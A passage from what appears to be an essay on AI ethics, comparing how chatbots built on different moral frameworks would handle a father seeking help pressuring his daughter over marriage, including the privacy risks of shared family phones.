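| Her parents will stop speaking to her | She may refuse, and fear may make her consent less than free | Her parents are harming the bond they ask her to honour | Depends on the module |
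| Her brothers will beat her | Help her get to safety | Help her get to safety | Help her get to safety, unless the module makes an exception to non-violence |

Leibo and colleagues would probably apply the provider's guardrails to the last row and leave the first to local custom. Their approach gives the least guidance on the middle row. The conflict would end if she married and everyone stayed on speaking terms, but it would also end if her parents gave way.

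When the father asks for help persuading her, a chatbot that respects her rights could help him explain his hopes honestly, but not help him threaten or deceive her. A chatbot that followed Metz might first ask him whether he had listened to her reasons. One using a module trained by his generation might just write the speech. Father and daughter may also share a phone, as many families do. A developer who took the experts' idea of collective privacy to mean that the conversation belongs to the household would then let him read her question before she had decided what to do.
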